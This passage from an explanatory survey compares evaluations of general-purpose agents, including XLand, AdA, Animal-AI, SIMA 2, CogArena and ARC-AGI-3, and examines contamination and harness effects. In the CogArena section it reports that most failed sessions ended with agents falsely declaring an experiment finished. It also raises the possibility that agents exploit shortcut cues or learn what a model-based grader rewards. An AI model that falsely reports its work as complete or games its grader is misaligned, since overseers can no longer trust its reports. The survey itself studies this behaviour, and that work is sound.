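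One hand-written game makes this less impressive. The agent again has to get another player onto a particular floor, but this player follows it around, so the agent only needs to walk there. The agent never scored, so it failed at this kind of goal even when the goal was possible, though the researchers may have been right to exclude the impossible tasks.

### Results on the hand-written games

The table describes how the final agent played some of these games.

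| Game | Behaviour of the final agent |
|---|---|
| Hide and seek | Kept a platform between itself and the seeker; as seeker, stayed right beside the hider |
| Capture the flag | Took the opponent's cube and usually found its way back |
| King of the hill | Usually reached the top and pushed the opponent away |
| Stop a sphere rolling down a slope | Threw it uphill and blocked it, often pinning it against a wall |
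| Cross a chasm by building a ramp | Fell in and stayed trapped |
| Reach a high floor by building several ramps | Never scored |
| Lead a follower to a floor | Never scored |

Across all 42 games, the agent averaged 585 of 900 points. This is at least 65% of what a perfect player would score, and probably more, since even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects.

The chasm is the clearest example of what the agent learned from the generator. Players could escape from anywhere in the training worlds, so dropping to a lower floor had never been a serious mistake. Generating more worlds would not have changed this, just as generating more CoinRun levels would not have moved the coin from the end of the level.

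The evidence for hide and seek is stronger than a description of good play. The researchers saved 13 versions of the agent during the last generation and played every version against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking. None had trained on the full game, but they had trained on parts of it, such as keeping sight of a player who was busy with something else.

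Another experiment tested whether the goal controlled the agent's behaviour. In 500 simple games, the researchers replaced the goal part-way through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent then scored almost the same as a copy whose memory they had erased at the moment of the change. If the agent had been following a fixed habit, or had a strong tendency to continue with the old goal, it would have scored lower.

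A short period of further training fixed some of the failures. On a selection of the hand-written games, the agent scored 39% of the maximum without practice and 77% after 100 million steps of further training, which took about half an hour. A new agent with the same amount of training scored 9%, so the earlier training had given the first agent a large head start. With further training, the first agent also learned to lead the follower to the floor, a solution it had not worked out unaided.

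### Trial and error, and a slab used as a ramp

Stooke and colleagues describe one episode as experimentation. The agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which works only if the purple cube is between them. It pushed all three together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement, looked again and stopped.

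The agent probably recognised that it had succeeded. It never receives its reward as an input, so it had to judge success from the image. The researchers could tell from its network's activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether its goal was satisfied. It is less certain that the agent was experimenting, because moving cubes at random and stopping when they look right would produce the same episode. The first two generations had also earned reward for satisfying a goal, undoing it and satisfying it again, so the habit of moving things around may have come directly from that training.

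A single episode can't distinguish the two explanations, but many runs of the puzzle could. If only the choice of middle cube mattered, a player who remembered which arrangements had failed would need two tries on average, while a player who chose at random each time would need three.

In another episode, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, although every raised area in training had been accessible. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor. The agent then held the slab still with a gadget that freezes an object for five seconds, and climbed it.

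This was a real solution to an unfamiliar problem, but the evidence that the agent meant to build a ramp is weak. The researchers say that the throwing could be a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving objects around when stuck. The agent's estimate of its future reward also suggests a lucky discovery, because it rose sharply only after the slab was fixed in place and the pyramid was in view. If the agent had frozen the slab in order to climb it, the estimate should already have risen by then. The failures with several ramps and with the chasm also suggest luck, though both tasks are harder. It would help to know how often the agent succeeds in this layout, and whether it also freezes slabs that have landed where they are useless.

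### Improvement over repeated attempts

In the 2023 study, an agent called AdA (for "Adaptive Agent") gets several attempts at each task. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, though the agent may face a different direction. The agent's memory carries over between attempts, while its network's weights stay fixed. AdA trained with one to six attempts per task, and Bauer and colleagues tested it with up to 13. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA receives its most recent reward as an input.

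The task with the two pyramids shows how improvement differs from zero-shot success. Suppose the agent knows that the sphere must touch a pyramid but not which one. No player can succeed more than 50% of the time on the first attempt. An agent that forgets everything between attempts will stay at 50%, while one that remembers can succeed every time from the second attempt on. Both agents do equally well on the first attempt, so a zero-shot test can't be used to distinguish them. In a task with no hidden rules, a capable agent might succeed at once and have nothing left to improve.

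Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks with new worlds and new combinations of goals and rules. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA's final attempt scored higher when it was given more attempts, and the largest gain usually came from increasing the number of attempts from one to two. Training on repeated attempts did not hurt its zero-shot performance, which matched that of an agent trained on single attempts.

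AdA's score can rise without AdA discovering the rules, because the world stays the same and an agent also benefits from remembering where the objects are and which route worked. In recordings from a hand-written task much like the pyramid example, AdA does try different pairs of objects, run into dead ends, and then go straight to the correct pair. An experimenter could measure how much of the general improvement comes from learning rules by keeping the rules the same and generating a new world for each attempt.

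The scores are relative to those of another version of AdA, which Bauer and colleagues trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA did as well as the version that had practiced those tasks, even if a person would have done much better.

### What AdA needed in order to adapt

AdA's memory is a transformer that can retrieve its stored internal activity from earlier steps. A recurrent network with only an LSTM-style memory did not adapt. When the researchers let it retrieve 64 stored moments, it closed most of the gap with the transformer. Retrieving particular past events therefore seems to matter more than the transformer design.

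Task selection was important here too. One method kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the reward it could get, and trained on them for as long as that was true. This method and a filter like the one from 2021 both did far better than random selection, and the archive method did better than the filter when there were many attempts.

Bauer and colleagues also varied three quantities:

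| What they varied | Range | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the transformer | 6 to 265 million weights | Larger was better, especially with many attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, especially with many attempts |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool was better, especially for the larger network |

For size and memory, the results fall roughly on a straight line when the graph shows the logarithm of the shortfall, 1 − S, where S is the score. If N is the number of weights, this means

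$$1 - S \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

with constants C and α. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling the network would remove about a fifth of the remaining shortfall (2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81). The line covers less than two factors of ten in size, and most of these comparisons use one training run per setting, so it would be risky to extend it far.

Larger networks also did better only when they first learned from a small teacher, the same one for every network in the size comparison. In a separate test without the teacher, the network with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million.

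Scores on five attempts kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five attempts take at most 1,500 steps. The 1,800 figure is a theoretical reach, because each of the six layers stores only 300 steps and anything older has to pass from layer to layer in summarised form. A longer memory gives the network direct access to more of the past.

The smaller task pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks. That is far more than the thousands of levels that CoinRun agents needed, but the number of worlds was also in the thousands. The larger pool had more of both, with 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, so we can't tell whether AdA needed more worlds or more games.

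The number of attempts in training also limited how long AdA kept improving. It stopped improving after 13 attempts when it had trained on at most six. It kept improving for more than half an hour of play when it had trained on up to 24 and had a longer memory.

### The comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and people. Median scores rose with the number of attempts, at least as steeply for AdA as for people. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one where the player must use one object to move another, which the generator very rarely produces. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because those tasks needed precise control.

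The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore also compared each group with its own best score, which is a fairer way to judge speed of improvement but removes any difference in final ability. "Human timescale" in the paper's title refers only to the minutes AdA spends on a new task. Its training took 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at normal speed.

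A more serious problem is that the researchers used scores on the hand-written tasks to choose AdA's training settings. AdA never trained on these tasks, but the researchers picked a version that did well on them. The Animal-AI entrants could do something similar because the server reported their scores each day. Because there were only 30 hand-written tasks, this selection may explain some of AdA's success relative to people. The researchers did not use the 1,000 generated tasks to choose settings, so the evidence that AdA improves over repeated attempts is stronger than the evidence for how it compares with people.

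### The same building blocks in training and testing

Every test in both studies uses XLand's own shapes, colours, relations and physics, so none is a new environment. By the five distances described at the start, most generated test tasks are new configurations or combinations, and the hand-written games are new tasks with familiar objects.

Even with a huge number of possible tasks, a test task may not be very new. In 2023 the researchers made sure that no test game was identical to a training game, but the two could still differ by only a single colour. Stooke and colleagues were stricter in 2021, when they also removed validation tasks too similar to the test set. Similarity is hard to define. They measure the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal gives a reward and the other does not.

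A test set can be far from training on this measure and still require little new behaviour. For example, the goal near(yellow sphere, purple pyramid) can be changed by replacing the yellow sphere with a black one. Each of the two relations can be true or false, and exactly one goal is met in two of the four combinations, so the distance is 0.5. Adding to the original goal a requirement that an opponent must not see the player gives a distance of only 0.25. Yet the black sphere calls for almost the same behaviour as the yellow one, while the added requirement means the player has to learn to hide.

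The hand-written games are more informative than the generated ones because people chose them to be unusual. Agents failed most clearly when a game broke a pattern shared by the generated games. Their successes are still meaningful, since an agent that had memorised particular games could not have played hide and seek or coped with a goal that changed half-way. The results support a broad ability within XLand, but don't show how much of it would carry over to different controls or physics.

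### Open successors

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers could not run the controls suggested above. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source set of grid worlds based on the same idea, with millions of ready-made tasks for agents that learn over repeated attempts. Its baseline agents train at millions of steps per second. At a million steps per second, AdA's 100 billion steps would take about 28 hours, compared with 23 days at the 2021 agent's 50,000 steps per second. Nikulin and colleagues report that the tasks are challenging for their baselines.

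XLand-MiniGrid is fast partly because it gives up 3D images and physics, which may also affect the conclusions drawn from it. Agents generalised much worse in Hill and colleagues' fixed-view grid than in their 3D room, so a failure in XLand-MiniGrid could reflect the grid more than the training method.

*Kinetix* (2024) keeps the physics. It has a generator of random control problems and 74 hand-designed levels, including a pinball machine, a lorry and a catapult. These levels require precise movement, navigation, planning or physical reasoning. It also has a graphical level editor, so an experimenter who suspects that an agent relies on some detail can draw two levels that differ only in that detail. Nobody outside DeepMind could do this for the slab and the upper floor.

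Open environments also allow tests of broader claims about this kind of training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, argues that agents that keep facing new challenges generalise better to unseen tasks and unfamiliar partners. The XLand studies support part of this, since selecting tasks at the right difficulty clearly beat random selection. But both studies tested agents mainly on tasks from the same generator used for training. A fairer trial would train one agent on a fixed set of Kinetix levels and another on a changing stream of levels, for the same number of steps, and compare them on hand-designed levels that were not used to choose either agent's settings.

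## Pretrained models in 3D worlds new to them

DeepMind's XLand agents were trained only in XLand, so the researchers could compare each test game with the training games. Researchers can't make this comparison as thoroughly for an agent built on a pretrained model, a large network trained on internet text and images before being connected to an environment. Such a model may have been trained on papers that describe the Animal-AI tests, even if it has never been run in the Animal-AI arena.

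### What a pretrained model may already know

Pretraining could help a model in several ways with the Animal-AI test that places food inside a transparent cylinder. The model may have learned general facts, for example that nobody can walk through glass. Its training data may include accounts of detour experiments on animals, in which the solution is to go round to the open end. The data may also include the test's published configuration file or even a description of a successful run.

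General facts in the training data don't invalidate the test, because a child knows them too. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contain the test items or their solutions. Descriptions of the experiments are a borderline case, because they don't reveal any particular layout, but a model trained on them has learned what kind of solution to look for. The 2019 competition kept its tests secret to try to prevent this.

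Pretraining also makes the generalisation gap hard to define, because a model trained mainly to predict text has no training score for a 3D arena. The experimenter has only the test score and must argue what the training data could have contributed to it. That argument matters most when scores are high, because contamination can explain a pass much better than a failure.

### Three language models in the Animal-AI arena

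*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks that the children had played, four from each level. Each model had three trials per task and no fine-tuning (further training on the tasks). The Claude version dates from June 2024 and the GPT version from May 2024, so the results are for models more than two years old.

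The table compares the models with the ten best competition agents and the 59 children who finished all the tasks. The "middle half" of the children leaves out the top and bottom quarters.

| Level | Language models' success | Comparable to the ten best 2019 agents | Overlaps with the middle half of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | some | no | no |
| 2. Preferences | some | no | no |
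| 3. Static obstacles | very low | yes | no |
| 4. Avoidance | very low | no | yes |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | sporadic | no | yes |
| 6. Generalisation | sporadic | no | no |
| 7. Internal modelling | very low | no | no |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | sporadic | yes | no |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | very low | yes | yes |
| 10. Causal reasoning | very low | yes | yes |

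The children did better than the models on every level, and no model beat the ten best agents from 2019 on any level. The models matched those agents only where both scored close to zero. On levels 9 and 10, the models' scores also overlapped with those of the middle half of the children, so about a quarter of the children did very badly there too. The 2019 agents are a harsh comparison because they were the ten best of more than 60 entrants.

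Each model had 12 trials per level, three on each of four tasks, so one pass is worth about 8 percentage points. Repeated trials are less informative than 12 different tests. A model that passes one task in all three trials scores 25%, and so does a model that passes three tasks once each. The repeats show how much a model's behaviour varies on one configuration, but not whether it copes with new variants.

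Mecattaf and colleagues criticise fixed question sets because new models may train on the questions, and they count it as an advantage of Animal-AI that its tasks can be varied. This study, however, used 40 fixed configurations that were already public. Contamination is a minor worry here because the scores were so low, but anyone who gets high scores from a newer model should also test it on fresh variants.

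The models also got a lot of help from the prompt, which gave them information that the 2019 agents had to learn from reward. This included the facts that transparent walls block movement, purple ramps can be climbed, grey blocks can be pushed, and the lights may go out. It also included advice to collect yellow balls before green ones, which is most of the solution to some delayed gratification tests.

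A second prompt added a worked example, with images and commands from a successful episode, to imitate the introductory video the children had watched. Mecattaf and colleagues tried it only on the first three levels, because of the cost and because the models scored so low on the later ones. The example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. If a model's true pass rate is 50%, the difference between two sets of 12 independent trials has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so most of these changes could easily be noise.

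### Moving by written command

The language models wrote short scripts, whereas the competition agents chose one action per image. "Go" moved the agent a given number of steps, "Turn" rotated it by a given number of degrees, and "Think" let the model reason in words without affecting the arena. The model received one new image after each script finished and could send at most 30 scripts per episode.

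The models received no images during a movement, so a model that turned 180 degrees would not see food 90 degrees to its right. In an object-permanence test, the food could roll out of sight during a movement, and the model would not see where it went. Even a player with a perfect memory could fail under these conditions. The models also had no command for waiting, although waiting helps in some delayed gratification tests.

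The models also had trouble aiming. Mecattaf and colleagues noticed that they often lined up almost correctly, just missed the food and had to come back for it. The prompt may have made this worse by telling the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. Suppose a green ball of size 1 lies 10 units away and 12 degrees to the right. An agent must pass within 1 unit of the ball to touch it, but if it goes straight ahead, it passes about 2.1 units to the left (10 × sin 12°). If it first turns right by 25 degrees, which the simulator rounds down to 24, it passes about 2.1 units to the right. It could face the ball by turning 42 degrees right and then 30 left, but the prompt doesn't mention this option.

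The prompt also told the models not to turn and move in the same script. With 30 scripts, a model could turn and then move at most 15 times, which leaves little margin in an arena with several pieces of food.

Some of the differences helped the models. Their images were 512 pixels wide, much larger than those the competition agents received, and the arena stood still while they reasoned, with no time limit. On balance the commands probably lowered their scores, though nobody has measured by how much. If a model often fails to reach food in the open on level 1, its scores on levels 3 to 10 are very weak evidence about physical reasoning. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that control may have been the main difficulty on some tasks, and they propose fine-tuning models on recordings of simple navigation before testing them again.

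### SIMA 2: fine-tuning on some games and testing on others

Google DeepMind did something similar on a much larger scale, but in commercial video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, December 2025) presents an agent that sees the game's screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. The team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast pretrained model, mainly on recordings of people playing, labelled with written instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

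This training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The team also tested Gemini models without any game training in the same ten worlds. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. These models had presumably read a great deal about such games, so their scores are good evidence that a model can know a lot about a game and still play it badly. The scores also make it more plausible that poor control held back the language models in Animal-AI.

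After training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often in these worlds as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. The people played under the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them, so the small gap between SIMA 2 and people partly reflects how slowly people react.

The SIMA Team describes these as tests on held-out tasks, but it held out only the saved states from which the tests start. The maps, menus and items were familiar to the agent, and the paper does not claim that every instruction was new. An agent told to craft a stone axe may have learned from many recordings of people crafting one, in which case the test is only a new configuration of a trained task.

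### Two games kept out of training

For a harder test, the team kept two games out of the training. ASKA is a survival game about building a Viking village. MineDojo is a set of tasks in the building game Minecraft. The team used 50 of these tasks, each with 15 random set-ups.

| | ASKA | MineDojo |
|---|---|---|
| What SIMA 1 could do | mostly basic actions, such as opening the map | two kinds of task |
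| What SIMA 2 could do | harder tasks, such as finding a campfire | tasks in 26 of 50 categories |
| SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 | more than 10 points | more than 10 points |
| People on their first attempt | about 32% (25 tasks) | about 19% (16 tasks) |

The figure of 26 categories may be less impressive than it sounds. If one success in 15 attempts was enough to count, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time on every task would complete about 27 of the 50 (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). SIMA 2 must have averaged more than 5%, given its lead over SIMA 1, but the number of categories is weak evidence of how reliable it was.

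The human players had experience with video games but had never played these two, and they received written instructions on the controls and main rules. The team counted only first attempts, because people learn a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People's failures more often came from running out of time, and the agent's from poor exploration. The human success rates also cover only a subset of the tasks, so a direct comparison would need SIMA 2's success rate on that subset.

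SIMA 2 then practised in ASKA. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and SIMA 2 trained on these attempts. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. By the end it succeeded on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. This shows that SIMA 2 can learn a new game, but by then ASKA had become a training world. The agent may also have learned what the Gemini model scores highly. A separate test, in which a person gave the instructions, provides better evidence. The practised agent built a shelter within an hour, which was further than the original SIMA 2 got.

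### How new Minecraft was to SIMA 2

SIMA 2's game training excluded Minecraft, but Gemini's pretraining data almost certainly included descriptions of it, because players have documented the game's materials, enemies and recipes online in great detail. The SIMA Team acknowledges this and chose MineDojo partly to test how far SIMA 2 could use what Gemini had learned about the game in pretraining. The human beginners lacked this advantage because the team chose people who had never played.

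Success in MineDojo is therefore evidence that the agent can use knowledge from text and pictures to act in a game it has never played, but only weak evidence that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. The first ability is still a real achievement, given how badly the untrained Gemini models did even in the ten training worlds.

ASKA is a better but imperfect test of that. An unfinished version of the game has been on sale since June 2024, about 18 months before the SIMA 2 paper, and the paper gives no cut-off date for Gemini's training data. If the data run past that month, they may include guides to ASKA. The game also shares many activities with the training games, including Valheim, which is also about Viking survival.

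To help separate recall from discovery, experimenters could change Minecraft's recipes, rename its materials and put the new rules in the game's own menus. An agent that relied on what it had read online would keep trying the old recipes, while one that read the menus would do about as well as before. Experimenters could also give both versions to people who had never played, to check whether the changes themselves made the game harder.

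SIMA 2 also walked to named objects in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces interactive worlds from a description or an image. The scenes did not exist before the test, so nobody could have published a guide to them, which rules out one kind of contamination. But the tasks mostly involved finding and approaching things, and the first trials were demonstrations without success rates.

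### CogArena: psychology experiments in a web browser

Memorised solutions are less of a problem when the test generates new material each time. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) does this for ten experiments from psychology and economics. The experiments are web pages rather than 3D worlds, but the agent has to operate them as an online participant would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their topics include memory, risky choices, repeated games with a partner, moral dilemmas, foraging and detecting fraudulent emails.

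The researchers ran four cheaper multimodal models (models that take both images and text): Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 nano and a Qwen3 model. Each did every experiment ten times, through the same harness, the software that turned its output into clicks and key presses. A session gets three scores between 0 and 1. The completion score depends on whether the agent got to the end and gave valid answers. The accuracy score compares it with people in the original study:

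$$\text{accuracy score} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ converts the difference into a percentile on a bell curve. An average human result scores 0.5, and a result one standard deviation better scores 0.84. The third score depends on whether the agent's answers show patterns typical of people. Each pattern scores 1 if it is statistically significant, 0.5 if it only points in the right direction, and 0 otherwise. The total weights completion at 15%, accuracy at 35% and human-like patterns at 50%.

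Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed all the completion checks. Of the 233 that failed, 191 ended because the agent declared the experiment finished when it wasn't. The table shows how often some of the patterns appeared, for the four models combined and for a program that pressed random keys. It includes only sessions with enough data to test for the pattern.

| Pattern | Models | Random keys |
|---|---|---|
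| Cooperates after the partner has cooperated | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Prefers to save more people | 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Tells fraudulent emails from real ones | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Prefers to save people who obey the law | 3 of 17 | 1 of 6 |
| Recognises images seen earlier | 0 of 25 | 1 of 10 |
| Forages longer in one place when travel is costly | 0 of 32 | 0 of 10 |

Fernandez and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, once per experiment. It earned full marks for human-like patterns in the image-recognition experiment, so the zero in the table does not reflect a limit shared by all current models. A single session is weak evidence for more detailed conclusions, because a given model often passed the test for a pattern in one session and failed it in the next.

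### Why human-like answers and correct answers diverge

Fernandez and colleagues call a human behavior pattern a capacity if doing the task well requires it, and a bias if it doesn't. For example, staying longer at a shrinking food supply when the next one is far away is a capacity, because it helps a forager get the most food. Preferences in moral dilemmas are biases. The four models showed 31% of the capacities that could be tested and 66% of the biases. An overall score for human-likeness therefore overstates what the models can do.

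An agent can also lose points for performing too well to look human. In one memory experiment, people recall word pairs better if the two words are related in meaning or came early in the list. An agent that recalled every pair would show neither effect, and CogArena would give it 0 for both. GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close to this. Its published scores imply an accuracy of about 0.82 in this experiment, well above the human average, but it earned only 0.33 for human-like patterns. CogArena classes both effects as capacities, which seems wrong for an agent with a near-perfect memory. This probably had little effect on the four cheaper models' scores, but it will penalise better models more.

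Good play can even make a pattern impossible to test. In the repeated game, the partner copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates does well, but its partner never defects, so the game can't show how the agent would respond to a defection.

A larger study, in which models had no interface to operate, found a similar divergence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 a set of 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, presented as text, images or video. The best models' answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers for text, 58% for images and 43% for video, while one half of the human participants accounted for over 90% of the variation in the other half's answers. Newer and larger models answered more like people, but this similarity rose much more slowly than their scores on tests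 of science, mathematics and coding. Many of the experiments, such as those about who is to blame for an accident, have no correct answer, so becoming more accurate doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more human.

### Possible shortcuts in CogArena

One experiment appears to contain a shortcut. Participants watch 200 moving dots for two seconds and report the direction in which some of them drift together. The harness gave the models single screenshots, which contain no motion. Yet Gemini 3 Flash answered better than chance in nine of its ten sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's published scores imply an accuracy of about 0.91, far above the average person's. Some other cue must have revealed the direction, perhaps the arrangement of the dots or something in the page's text, but the paper does not identify it. A simple control would be to make all the dots move at random while the program still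 records one direction as correct. An agent that still scored above 50% would be using something other than the motion.

Contamination could also come from published results. CogArena draws new stimuli for most of its experiments in every session, so a model can't simply memorise the answers. But the experiments and their results are well known. A model trained on text saying that most people choose to save the larger group can reproduce that preference without weighing up the dilemma. This might explain why the models showed so many of the biases. However, four of the six biases come from the moral dilemmas, which consist of text, and the models may handle text better than moving dots or a foraging game. New experiments whose human results are still unpublished would help to distinguish these explanations.

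## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, set up a small studio to invent new games and kept most of them secret, because a model cannot recall the solution to a game that nobody has written about. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised April 2026) presents 135 of these games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the shapes on the screen are, what the controls do and how to win.

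### How a game works

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes how a model receives the grid as text, along with the available actions and its progress through the levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players should need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

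Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. The Foundation's limit for random play is one success in 10,000 tries, although it accepts a higher rate on first levels (1 in 355 for the public game ls20).

In the public game s5i5, the grid contains coloured parts with adjustable lengths. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes the model kept while playing it. According to one note, a click at (39, 4) shortens the part in colour 9, a click at (59, 11) lengthens the part in colour 14, and a click at (49, 18) rotates something. A player can learn these controls only by clicking and comparing the images before and after. At level 8, Astra planned to extend the colour 8 part to length 3, shorten the colour 10 part to 2, and then shorten the colour 8 part to 1, so the order of the moves evidently mattered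 too. The game never states its goal, and the player finds out that an arrangement was right when the next level starts.

### Public games, hidden games and human players

The Foundation published 25 games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), and kept two other sets of 55 games each hidden. It tests companies' models on the semi-private set, sending those games to the companies' servers, and reserves the fully private set for its prize competition. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones.

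The Foundation chose this split to avoid what it thinks went wrong with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its two earlier sets of static puzzles. Their hidden puzzles resembled the public ones, so a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt did not mention it. Its training data evidently included such puzzles, though this does not show that anyone added them on purpose.

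Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The Foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt, and sent the others back to their designers. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

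### Working out a score

The score depends on how many actions an agent uses compared with people. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the agent's number of actions. The baseline comes from the middle of the ranking of people who completed the level (if their number is even, it comes from whichever of the two middle players needed more actions). If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its level scores $S_l$ and its score $E$ for the game are

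$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right), \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The paper's printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow a score of up to 132% on a level, but the paper's text and *VISTA* (2026) both give the maximum as 115%.

Suppose a game has six levels, and people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three. An agent completes them in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then gets stuck. Its scores for these levels are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The six levels have weights 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the agent scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/21 = 10.7%. This is already below the limit of 6/21, or 28.6%, set by the first term in the formula for E. An agent that finished all six levels, using twice as many actions as people on each, would score 25%.

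ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for an hour or try out a thousand moves in its own calculations without lowering its score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that resets also count.

To save money, the Foundation stops an agent that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. The agent then gets no credit for that level or any later one. The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow solution would earn less than 4% for that level anyway, but losing the later levels can lower the score much more. For example, an agent might explore for a long time on level 2 of a six-level game, use six times the human number of actions there, and play the other five levels at human speed. It would score 91% without the limit and 5% with it. This case is plausible because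 ARC Prize observes that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

The first published scores used a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March. Against that baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The April revision put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. An agent could reach that score by passing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in ten.

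All scores in the table are for the semi-private games. The last column gives the harness, which here also manages the model's memory between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official, original prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
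| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% before July. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced a new system prompt that more openly encouraged models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the earlier models because of the cost, so a little of the early rise may come from the prompt. The figure for Opus 5 could be too low because ARC Prize only had time to test it at High reasoning effort, not at Max, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

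The newest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November. By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model above 97%. The list does not include the harness used, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 fits Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, not the Standard harness. The November scores may well be adapter scores too.

Most other models on the list score far lower. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.44% on the games. Evidently, a model that is good at inferring a rule from given examples can still do badly when it has to find its own, though different harnesses could account for some of the gap.

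### Which figure measures the model

Models such as Astra reason privately before they reply. The Standard harness keeps the reply, including any notes in it, but discards the private reasoning. According to OpenAI, in July the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 screens fit within that limit, while people need about 50 actions to complete level 6 of the public game vc33. A model would therefore lose its discoveries as old messages were dropped unless it kept copying them into new replies.

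The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter condenses the older parts instead of cutting them off, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had made both changes itself in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

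Astra's results with different amounts of reasoning, from ARC Prize, show how much depends on this:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

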